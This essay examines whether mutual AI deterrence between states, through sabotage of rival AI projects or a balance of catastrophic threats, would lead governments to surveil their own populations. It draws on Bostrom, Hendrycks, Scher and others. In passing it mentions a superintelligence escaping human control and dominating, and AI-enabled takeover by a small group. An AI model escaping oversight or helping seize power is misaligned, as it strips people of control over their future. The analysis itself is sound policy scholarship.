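# Would mutual AI deterrence push states to control their own populations more tightly?

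## How mutual deterrence between states could lead to control at home

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that the actor wants to avoid. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on it to keep each other from using nuclear weapons, and some strategists now expect states with powerful AI to restrain one another in a similar way. Such threats work on governments because they have cities and territory to protect and officials who want to live. They work badly on a lone attacker who accepts death or a group that nobody can find. If AI gives such people the means to kill on a large scale, governments may start to watch their own populations, including people who have broken no law. That surveillance would be a response to terrorism, and whether deterrence between states would itself lead to surveillance is a separate question.

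### Punishment, denial and the undeterrable actor

The simplest model compares two products. As the reference article *Deterrence theory* sets it out, a threat works when

p × C > q × B

Here p is the probability that the defender carries out the threat, C is what the attacker loses if that happens, q is the probability that the attack succeeds, and B is what the attacker gains from success.

A defender can change either side of the inequality. Punishment raises the left side. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted by the Atlantic Council (2021), says it often involves "threatening to destroy large portions of an opponent's civilian population and industry". Denial lowers q by making an act impossible or likely to fail, whatever the actor wants. In Swan's example from *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, the owner of a parked car who fits an anti-theft device and leaves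 nothing valuable on the seat threatens nobody, but thieves will tend to try another car.

Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces denial to two traditions, one in which the defender persuades the opponent that an attack is hopeless and another in which the defender removes the option to attack. The difference hardly matters for a thief who gives up at the sight of a steering lock, but it matters a great deal for someone who would try anyway.

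Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that strategists widely date this condition to the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had reasonably secure means of striking back. Missile submarines helped most, because no attacker could expect to find them all. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

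*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic in a formula. Let V be the prize for a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before any reply, D the damage from retaliation, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking pays only if V is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the threshold is 102 when π, the chance of disarming the enemy, is one in two. The threshold rises to 910 when π is one in ten and grows without limit as π approaches zero, so neither side then needs to rush.

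All of this assumes an attacker who has something to lose and can be located. An undeterrable actor is a person or group that no threat of punishment would stop. In the first model, C is close to zero for someone ready to die. A faction, meaning an organised group inside a state or its institutions that acts without the government's authority, can bring p close to zero if no one can locate it. Bostrom uses the phrase "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. That figure is a guess, but in a country of 60 million it would mean more than 60 people whom even certain capture would not deter.

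That leaves denial, in the sense of taking away the option to attack. Against an unknown individual, a state must either keep the means of attack out of reach or catch the person before the attack. Catching people beforehand requires information about what people are doing.

### Two meanings of "mutual AI deterrence"

"Mutual AI deterrence" can mean two different arrangements. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers them. The targets are data centres and the organisations that run them. In the second arrangement, each side could use AI to do catastrophic harm, through new weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and each holds back because the other could retaliate, as with nuclear weapons under mutual assured destruction (MAD).

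A balance of this second sort is far from certain to hold. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report worries that AI could help a state find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would thwart such efforts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI might expose weaknesses faster than states can build new weapons. Work on the first of the newest American missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. *Strategic Preemption* argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people) offers no second strike at all, because the winner would dominate the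 loser in every domain. Sabotage may not be a lasting substitute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect an AI deterrence regime to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

If the pessimists are right, mutual deterrence might not last long enough to change much inside any country. If it does last, the two arrangements would affect the population differently. A rival that threatens data centres cares mainly about what large organisations build, so a government would look first to the staff and security of those organisations. Under a balance of catastrophic threats, a government would also have reason to look to private people, because they might come to hold some of the same weapons and a foreign government might treat an attack by them as the state's own.

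### The argument in five premises

The case that all this ends in domestic control runs as follows.

1. AI puts catastrophic power within reach of individuals or factions.
2. No threat of punishment will stop some of them.
3. Guarding materials and tools will not be enough.
4. Governments will therefore watch people.
5. The watching will extend to radical opinion and lawful dissent.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the fullest case for the opening premise in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that mass killing has required both motive and ability, and that the people with the ability have mostly had careers and a lot to lose. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, although its attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola failed. Amodei fears that a capable model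 could give a disturbed loner the skill of a trained virologist. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treated the danger from cyberattacks as already proven, citing the company's Claude Mythos Preview model.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a biological attack still depends on materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill. This is a fair point against the biological figures in particular, because a tiny chance is still tiny after it doubles.

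Amodei raises the objection that most would-be mass killers are unstable, and may not be suited to months of patient laboratory work or to a weapon likely to infect its user. He answers that ideological terrorists do plan patiently, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. The premise about motive requires very few such people, so it is hard to dispute. It is much less clear how many of them would also obtain the means.

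Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why guarding the tools gets harder with time. The cost of training the best AI model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a gaming laptop within a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first track a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive while achieving less. Kapoor and Narayanan add that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

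The third premise is strong for AI models but unproven for the physical ingredients an attacker would also need. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom-made genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. At the time of his essay, no federal rule required them to screen for it. The study shows that existing safeguards were weak, but not whether mandatory screening, which Amodei supports, would work.

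The case that states would turn to monitoring their own people rests largely on Bostrom, who argues that if mass destruction became easy enough, states would have to watch citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing it. Identifying and stopping people before they commit a crime is called preventive policing. States might be able to afford it, since Bostrom calculates that continuously monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Anthropic observes that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that need.

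But Bostrom's claim is about what states would need in an extreme case, while the premise is a prediction about what they will do. States have other options. Toner would use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread to prepare for it, with vaccines, protective equipment, disease monitoring and better cyber defence. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour this kind of resilience, but they say governments neglect it because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while an executive can restrict AI companies on its own. For much the same reason, surveillance appeals to an executive that wants to act quickly.

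Preventing plots does not logically require a state to police opinions. Bostrom defends only the capacity to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, and warns that the same surveillance could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. The pressure to police opinions comes from the difficulty of finding plotters. Suppose that one person in a million is planning an attack, and that a screening method catches every one of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. In a country of 60 million, it would flag 60 plotters and about 600,000 harmless people. Police who want to shorten that list will look for traits that distinguish plotters, and hostile opinions are an obvious candidate.

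History has precedents for states both tightening control and relaxing it. Kapoor and Narayanan link the spread of terrorism after the invention of dynamite to the growth of FBI surveillance. They also note that American courts and officials eventually rolled back restrictions on encryption software, which the government had justified as a way to let police read criminals' messages.

### Fear of the attack and fear of retaliation

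None of the five premises involves a rival state. Even if they all hold, a government could take every step simply because it feared the attack itself. A country with no foreign enemies to deter would have the same reason to watch its people.

The other source of pressure is fear that a foreign power will blame the government for what someone on its soil did, and strike. Suppose that state A threatens to retaliate for any AI-made catastrophe that originates in state B. A may be unable to tell a private attack from an official one, or may decide to hold B responsible either way. The threat will not deter an attacker who is indifferent to B's fate, but it gives B's leaders a motive for control at home. They would be punished for an act they never ordered, and they can protect themselves only by controlling the people who might commit it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that, in AI deterrence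 as in nuclear security, there is always someone who does not get the word. A subordinate within the government who acts without orders can bring retaliation on the whole country, which gives leaders a reason to watch insiders first.

Bostrom describes a case near the border between the two. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community", much like a failed state that shelters pirates. Its neighbours would have grounds to complain, but complaint is weaker than deterrence. Deterrence causes the monitoring only when the neighbours threaten to punish the state for what its people do.

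The effect of such a threat is also less predictable than it seems. Retaliation depends on working out who was responsible, and *Beyond deterrence* counts this among the weaknesses of punishment that denial avoids. Surveillance records might help an innocent government show that it had no part in an attack, but they would also make it harder for that government to claim that it did not know.

### Four levels of control

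"Watching people" can mean anything from a background check to a camera in every home, so it helps to separate four levels.

1. **Guarding materials and tools.** A company that makes DNA to order checks each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens.
2. **Vetting people with access.** A laboratory runs background checks on staff before they may handle those pathogens.
3. **Watching named suspects.** Police track the members of a particular group because they have evidence that it is trying to build a biological weapon with AI.
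4. **Monitoring the whole population.** An agency buys bulk data about ordinary citizens from private companies and uses AI to search it for signs of danger. Amodei wants the United States to close the legal gap that permits such purchases.

Some measures guard a tool by sorting people. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order excluded people by nationality, without examining any of them.

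A government that vets laboratory staff is already monitoring people, which satisfies the fourth premise, but it leaves nearly everyone else alone. The fear of a surveillance state is that governments will expand this monitoring to everyone.

Governments have faced versions of this problem before, with nuclear weapons, plutonium, pathogens and terrorists. We can compare their responses by asking five questions. Whom did they watch? Why did they do it, and in particular, did they fear the attack itself or a foreign power's retaliation? Did the surveillance stop attacks that would otherwise have happened? Did it reach people engaged in lawful dissent? Did the government keep the powers and the files after the danger had passed?

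## The proposal for mutual AI sabotage and what it asks of states at home

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. Under their strategy, states would deter one another from racing to dominance, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states (nonproliferation), and compete by strengthening their own economies and armed forces. Nearly all the measures that would affect people at home belong to nonproliferation, so whether deterrence would lead states to tighten domestic control depends largely on whether it requires nonproliferation.

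### Why states would sabotage each other's AI projects

The paper is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state built such a system and controlled it, that state could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the system itself might do so. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable a rival's project before it succeeds.

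*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe attacks on a rival's AI project. It starts with espionage. Hackers or "extorted insiders", employees under pressure from a foreign service, may then covertly damage the project. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres. The paper proposes that governments make these steps clear beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

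In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They also distinguish MAIM from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would disable the AI project itself, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. In the inequality p × C > q × B, sabotage mostly lowers q, the chance of success, so MAIM is closer to denial than to punishment.

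Sabotage would be a weak punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still steer a determined state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection.

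It is uncertain whether states would attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, though they think an evident intelligence explosion might change that. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI development has no unmistakable event comparable to a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, and its rival might never find the right moment to act. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat works only if the relevant decision-makers already believe in it.

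In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he puts the chance of the United States backing down at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence.

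For domestic control, however, the attacks matter more than whether the United States gives way. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks effectively, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so but the United States continues anyway. A government that continued would be defending its AI projects against ongoing sabotage, and would have a strong reason to investigate anyone who could get near them. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how MAIM could fail to restrain states and still lead to tighter security at home.

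### From rational states to everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like MAD, requires dangerous AI capabilities to be "restricted to rational actors". An escalation ladder works only against someone who understands the warnings and wants to avoid the next step. If an extremist faction acquired a large stock of AI chips, clear warnings would do little to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to prevent chip smuggling partly to preserve deterrence.

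This is the paper's most direct link between deterring states and controlling everyone else, but it is weaker than the comparison with MAD suggests. MAD depends on rationality because the only protection is the enemy's fear of retaliation, whereas sabotage can stop even an irrational group if someone can find its data centre. MAIM depends most on dangerous projects being large enough to detect and fragile enough to sabotage.

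MAIM is also meant to deter AI development far more advanced than a lone attacker would need. A model could help someone make a dangerous virus long before it could run an AI laboratory without human help. Two superpowers might deter each other from an intelligence recursion while less advanced models with dangerous biological skills kept spreading.

Nonproliferation is aimed at this second danger. It limits what terrorists are capable of doing, whatever they intend.

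### The measures at home

The paper proposes six main domestic measures and adds a seventh, monitoring user behaviour, in an answer to a question about its strategy. Most of these measures guard tools or vet people with access.

| Measure | Level of control | Who is affected | Does rivalry between states add a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking advanced AI chips | Guarding materials and tools | Chip makers, dealers and data-centre owners | Yes: chip records help reveal large projects |
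| No public release of models with expert-level virology skills | Guarding materials and tools | Developers and users of open-weight models | Little |
| Looser legal limits on background checks | Vetting people with access | AI staff and applicants | Yes: some may be foreign recruits |
| Sharing information about dismissed staff judged high risks | Vetting people with access | Former AI staff | Yes, for the same reason |
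| Insider threat programmes | Vetting people with access | Current AI staff | Yes, for the same reason |
| Customer identity checks | Vetting people with access | Customers of AI companies | Little |
| Monitoring user behaviour | Between watching suspects and monitoring everyone | Users of AI services | Only if rivals want proof of how people use AI |

The effect of the customer measures depends on how widely companies apply them. Checking the identity of a biologist who wants help with dangerous pathogens is ordinary vetting. Checking every account would cover a large part of the population, though it would only show who the customers were. Monitoring behaviour goes further because a company has to examine the activity of harmless users to find the few who are planning harm. AI companies already do some of this monitoring.

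The proposal to share warnings about dismissed staff could stop someone who tried to steal model weights at one company from getting a job at another, but it could also keep out an employee who was really dismissed for complaining about safety. How likely that is would depend on who decides that a person is high-risk and whether that person can appeal. Nuclear employers have long experience of similar screening.

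Hendrycks and colleagues oppose some harsher measures, including a mass removal of foreign researchers and attempts by AI companies to build security strong enough to keep out a superpower. Governments may be less restrained. The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 concerned access to models, but it sorted people by nationality, much as a mass removal of foreign researchers would.

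None of the seven measures requires the police to look for people with radical opinions. Six involve only the first two levels of control, and the seventh applies only to people who use AI services. Even if governments adopted all seven, the result would fall far short of general surveillance of political life.

Most of the measures on the list would make sense even without MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage will work, but they say many of the paper's proposals are worth adopting, especially those on nonproliferation. So if deterrence increases control at home, it must do so through what rivals do or demand.

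### Proving that no hidden project exists

One such demand is for proof, because a state that holds back will want to know that its rival has not moved its work somewhere secret. Delaney expects that without good verification, each side would feel pressure to break out first.

Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements, but no comparable measurement can show that an AI system is harmless. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons.

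Large data centres are visible, but important research can be done on little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. It found that developers had worked out around half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more computing power, so a complete project is easier to detect than its early stages.

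If inspectors cannot verify compliance by monitoring chips, they will turn to people. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 28 ways to check that a country is obeying an international ban on advanced AI research. Inspectors might interview researchers and officials, give them polygraph tests, search their homes and computers under international warrants, or run sting operations in which a fake recruiter offers work on a secret project. Companies doing permitted research might have to install monitoring software on employees' work devices, or have staff work in secure rooms without their own phones.

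Scher does not endorse every item, and is discussing a treaty to halt development, which demands much more than MAIM in its simplest form. Still, the list shows how a foreign government's suspicion could lead to surveillance at home. A country might accept these checks even if it did not fear terrorism, because its rival might attack if it refused.

The number of people under scrutiny could still be small. Scher's estimates of the relevant researchers range from thousands, if only technical staff at the leading companies count, to tens of millions, if the group includes all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. Watching that many specialists would burden their profession heavily but could leave most other people largely unaffected.

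Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of the research by the time any such treaty takes effect. Spying on human researchers would then reveal less, so inspectors would have to monitor how people and organisations use AI. Under one measure in the catalogue, automated filters would check all AI use on monitored chips, including users' prompts and the models' answers, for forbidden research.

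A filter of this kind could reach nearly everyone who uses AI. Scher suggests that it report only likely violations to human reviewers, which would protect privacy as long as the rules held. But a government that could search every conversation for AI research could also search for other subjects. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse verification methods for political repression. This is the clearest way deterrence between states could lead to the monitoring of a whole population, and it does not depend on radical opinion.

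MAIM does not have to go that far. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its more minimal forms need no new treaty, since states can rely on ordinary espionage, and that verification would make it more stable. Their examples of verification, checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, apply mainly to equipment. The burden on people would grow if rivals came to believe that the important work was happening elsewhere.

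Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could also reassure rivals by making credible promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. For instance, it might write respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow and limit how officials use the models. Most of these limits would fall on the government, and private citizens would hardly notice them.

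But such promises have to survive a large shift in power and changes of leadership. Patell and Guest think restraint would be hard to make credible if America were certain to gain overwhelming superiority. It becomes more feasible when rivals are unsure whether that will happen, which is roughly the situation now.

### Foreign recruits and hired saboteurs

Sabotage also gives a government a new reason to distrust insiders, because even a loyal employee might give in to blackmail. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes assassinating leading researchers and secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up data centres.

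Deterrence would bring many more harmless people under suspicion than the fear of terrorism alone would. A company worried about terrorists might look for employees with violent sympathies, but one worried about a foreign intelligence service would have to ask about debts, affairs, relatives abroad and anything else that could make someone vulnerable to pressure.

Hired saboteurs could spread that suspicion beyond the staff. If someone cuts the cables to a data centre, investigators may not know whether a foreign state paid for it or a local opponent of the site acted independently. They would have a legitimate reason to investigate, but they might be tempted to start with people who had protested lawfully against the site. MAIM could therefore lead to surveillance of dissent even if no government set out to police opinion.

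In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects each side to have strong incentives for extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, as in the Cold War. He notes that China has far fewer limits on domestic counterintelligence than the United States, and that open societies are easier to spy on. An American government that felt exposed might loosen its own limits to narrow the gap.

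Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation, and to let each other see more of those projects. Delaney concludes that a country that favoured MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking have less reason to use missiles.

This advice should reduce the pressure to watch staff, but it is awkward to put into practice. An insider threat programme cannot easily catch employees who might help terrorists while overlooking those who report to a superpower, because both may copy files they do not need or fail to mention contacts they meet. A government would also find it hard to tell voters that it was deliberately leaving its most valuable laboratories open to foreign spies. Arnold calls it an open question whether either side would accept the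 other's espionage in exchange for stability.

Tight control of staff can undermine deterrence. Scher ranks whistleblowers among the most effective ways to discover a secret project, and suggests paying them and offering their families asylum. An insider threat programme that treated every disclosure as a betrayal would silence the people best placed to reassure a rival. A state that wanted MAIM to last would therefore have to protect some disclosures, although a state with something to hide would suppress them.

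Governments could also direct some of the pressure at foreign states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists coercion of AI personnel alongside theft of model weights and sabotage of infrastructure among the hostile acts that an American deterrence policy should address. A state whose intelligence service blackmails AI personnel has something to lose, unlike a suicidal loner, so threatening it might prevent some attempts and leave fewer for employers to detect. No US government office is currently responsible for extending deterrence to these threats.

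### A few guarded data centres

The best argument that MAIM would reduce domestic control is that it might keep the most powerful AI in a few places. If rivals attacked any project that seemed to be racing ahead, development might slow, and governments would know which sites to guard. They could vet several thousand people thoroughly and leave everyone else alone. Slower development would also leave more time for the preparations that Toner favours.

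That benefit depends on AI remaining centralised. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. But Wildeford and Delaney had warned some months earlier that developers might spread training across many sites or build concealed ones. The threat of sabotage would give developers a reason to try. Guarding data centres also cannot recall models that are already public. Deterrence could therefore keep the newest systems in a few places for a while, but it would not remove the danger from a lone attacker with an older model.

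Lonergan (2025) notes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that the party to be deterred may be a company, whose interests differ from its government's. Foreign officials may not distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American state power. An attacker under MAIM would not need to make the distinction either, since a strike on a data centre stops the work whoever owns it. A government could therefore face sabotage over a project it never ordered, which would give it good reason to supervise its AI companies closely.

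Closely supervising a few companies would be much less intrusive than watching a whole population, but it would put the government near the most powerful surveillance tools ever built. *Against racing to AGI* raises the question of whether MAIM might concentrate power enough for a small group to take over with AI's help.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that "an AI-driven surveillance apparatus" could support "an unshakable totalitarian regime" in a state that gained a monopoly on superintelligence. MAIM is meant to prevent any state from gaining that monopoly, but it does not protect citizens from their own government. Two rival states could refrain from sabotaging each other's data centres while each used its own to monitor its entire population.

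The paper returns to surveillance and censorship in the political stability section of its part on competitiveness. It also suggests giving citizens individual keys to a share of the country's AI computing power, so that they would keep some influence as AI took over more work. This is the only proposal in the paper that would give the public some control over the hardware itself. It would protect people only if the government could not run their share of the chips without their keys.

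## Bostrom's thought experiment of easily made nuclear bombs

Sabotaging a rival's data centres would do nothing about a weapon that anyone could make at home. Bostrom makes the best-known argument that such a weapon would force states to watch everyone, and he begins with an alternative history.

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which later made reactors and bombs possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through metal between two sheets of glass.

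In this story Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he has to tell them why, and that spreads the idea. Even if he and Albert Einstein convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, the dismissed physicists will wonder what the secret is until some of them work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it for themselves.

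After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to control the bomb's ingredients. They cannot abolish metal, but they can confiscate glass and batteries and execute people who keep them. To enforce the ban, they pay informers, raid homes and monitor digital communications around the clock. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

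Guarding materials is normally the mildest level of control, but in Bostrom's thought experiment it requires monitoring the whole population, because the materials are in every house. Toner's inspectors face the same problem, since they end up suspecting anyone with a large enough plot of land.

The barrier to private nuclear weapons is access to nuclear material, rather than the price of energy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000, and that a large American bomb, the B83, cost about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 money. Private buyers cannot get the nuclear material, though some people in the 1970s expected plutonium fuel to weaken that barrier.

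### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways), and nobody can put one back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies (about 1.25 billion deaths today), or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

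The semi-anarchic default condition describes the present world and has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
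- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual, whom no punishment would deter.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen illustrates why with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants have hardly ever seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, one of them might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a vulnerable world could look safe until its science improved.

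Whether a weapon counts as a black ball depends on how easy it is to make and how much damage it does. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. AI could make real weapons easier to make or more destructive. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not the AI itself escapes control.

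### Why policing is what remains

Bostrom considers several other protections against easy nukes and finds that none works. Censorship at best delays the spread of the secret, because other people will rediscover it. Controls on materials fail when the materials are already everywhere. Deterrence fails because attackers with nothing to lose care little about being caught, even if capture is certain.

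Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual by changing people's motives might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even roughly, how many willing attackers a new weapon would need to devastate civilisation. It might be one, a thousand or a million. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so halving removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and about 5 per cent if it covers six.

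That leaves preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. This conclusion follows largely because the thought experiment rules out the alternatives, by assuming that every home has the ingredients and that nothing can protect a city from the blast. A pathogen designed with AI would fit both assumptions less well, since its maker would still need biological materials and the public might have vaccines or filtered air.

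### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone.

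People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Encryption doesn't keep their messages private, because the cameras can see the screen. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until investigators need them. Other software and other people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

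Bostrom supposes that the cost might fall to $140 per person per year, but no one has built a system to test this. For roughly 8.3 billion people, that comes to about $1.16 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of world output, which is now around $120 trillion at market exchange rates. The burden would be very uneven. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, the tags would take 14 per cent of output. The budget also assumes few false alarms. One per person per day, at a minute each, would occupy about 25 million full-time officers.

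It is clearer that surveillance is getting cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI dramatically reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance needs. Bostrom thinks a cheap enough Panopticon might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. Surveillance could then spread without any black ball or foreign threat, as people accepted one convenient device after another.

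### How reliable interception would have to be

One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If one in eighty of them tried to cause mass destruction in a given year, the police would face 100 attempts. Suppose that any success would be a disaster, as with the pathogen, and that the yearly chance of disaster must stay below 1 per cent. If r is the probability of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

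1 − r¹⁰⁰ < 0.01

This requires r to be about 0.9999, so the police must stop 99.99 per cent of attempts. Rates that sound impressive fall well short.

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

Even the 1 per cent annual risk in the last row amounts to a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a century. Real attempts would also not be independent, because if one attacker found a way to fool the tag's software, others could copy it.

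Police would not need to be as effective against city-destroying bombs. If each bomb killed a million people, it would take about 1,250 to reach Bostrom's threshold for deaths, although the economy might collapse long before that. If there were 100 attempts a year and police stopped 99 per cent of them, about one city would be lost each year. Civilisation might survive that for some time, but no public would consider it a success.

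### A prediction and a conditional recommendation

Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, if that would prevent another attack. He is not recommending this. A Panopticon would probably be popular too, and governments might also try milder versions, such as tags only for people on a list of suspects. Without a warning as unmistakable as the loss of cities, he thinks the will to act may never appear.

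Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, doubts that disasters have such effects. Commenting on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. But people still disagree about how that pandemic began, whereas the cause of a nuclear explosion in a city would be much harder to dispute.

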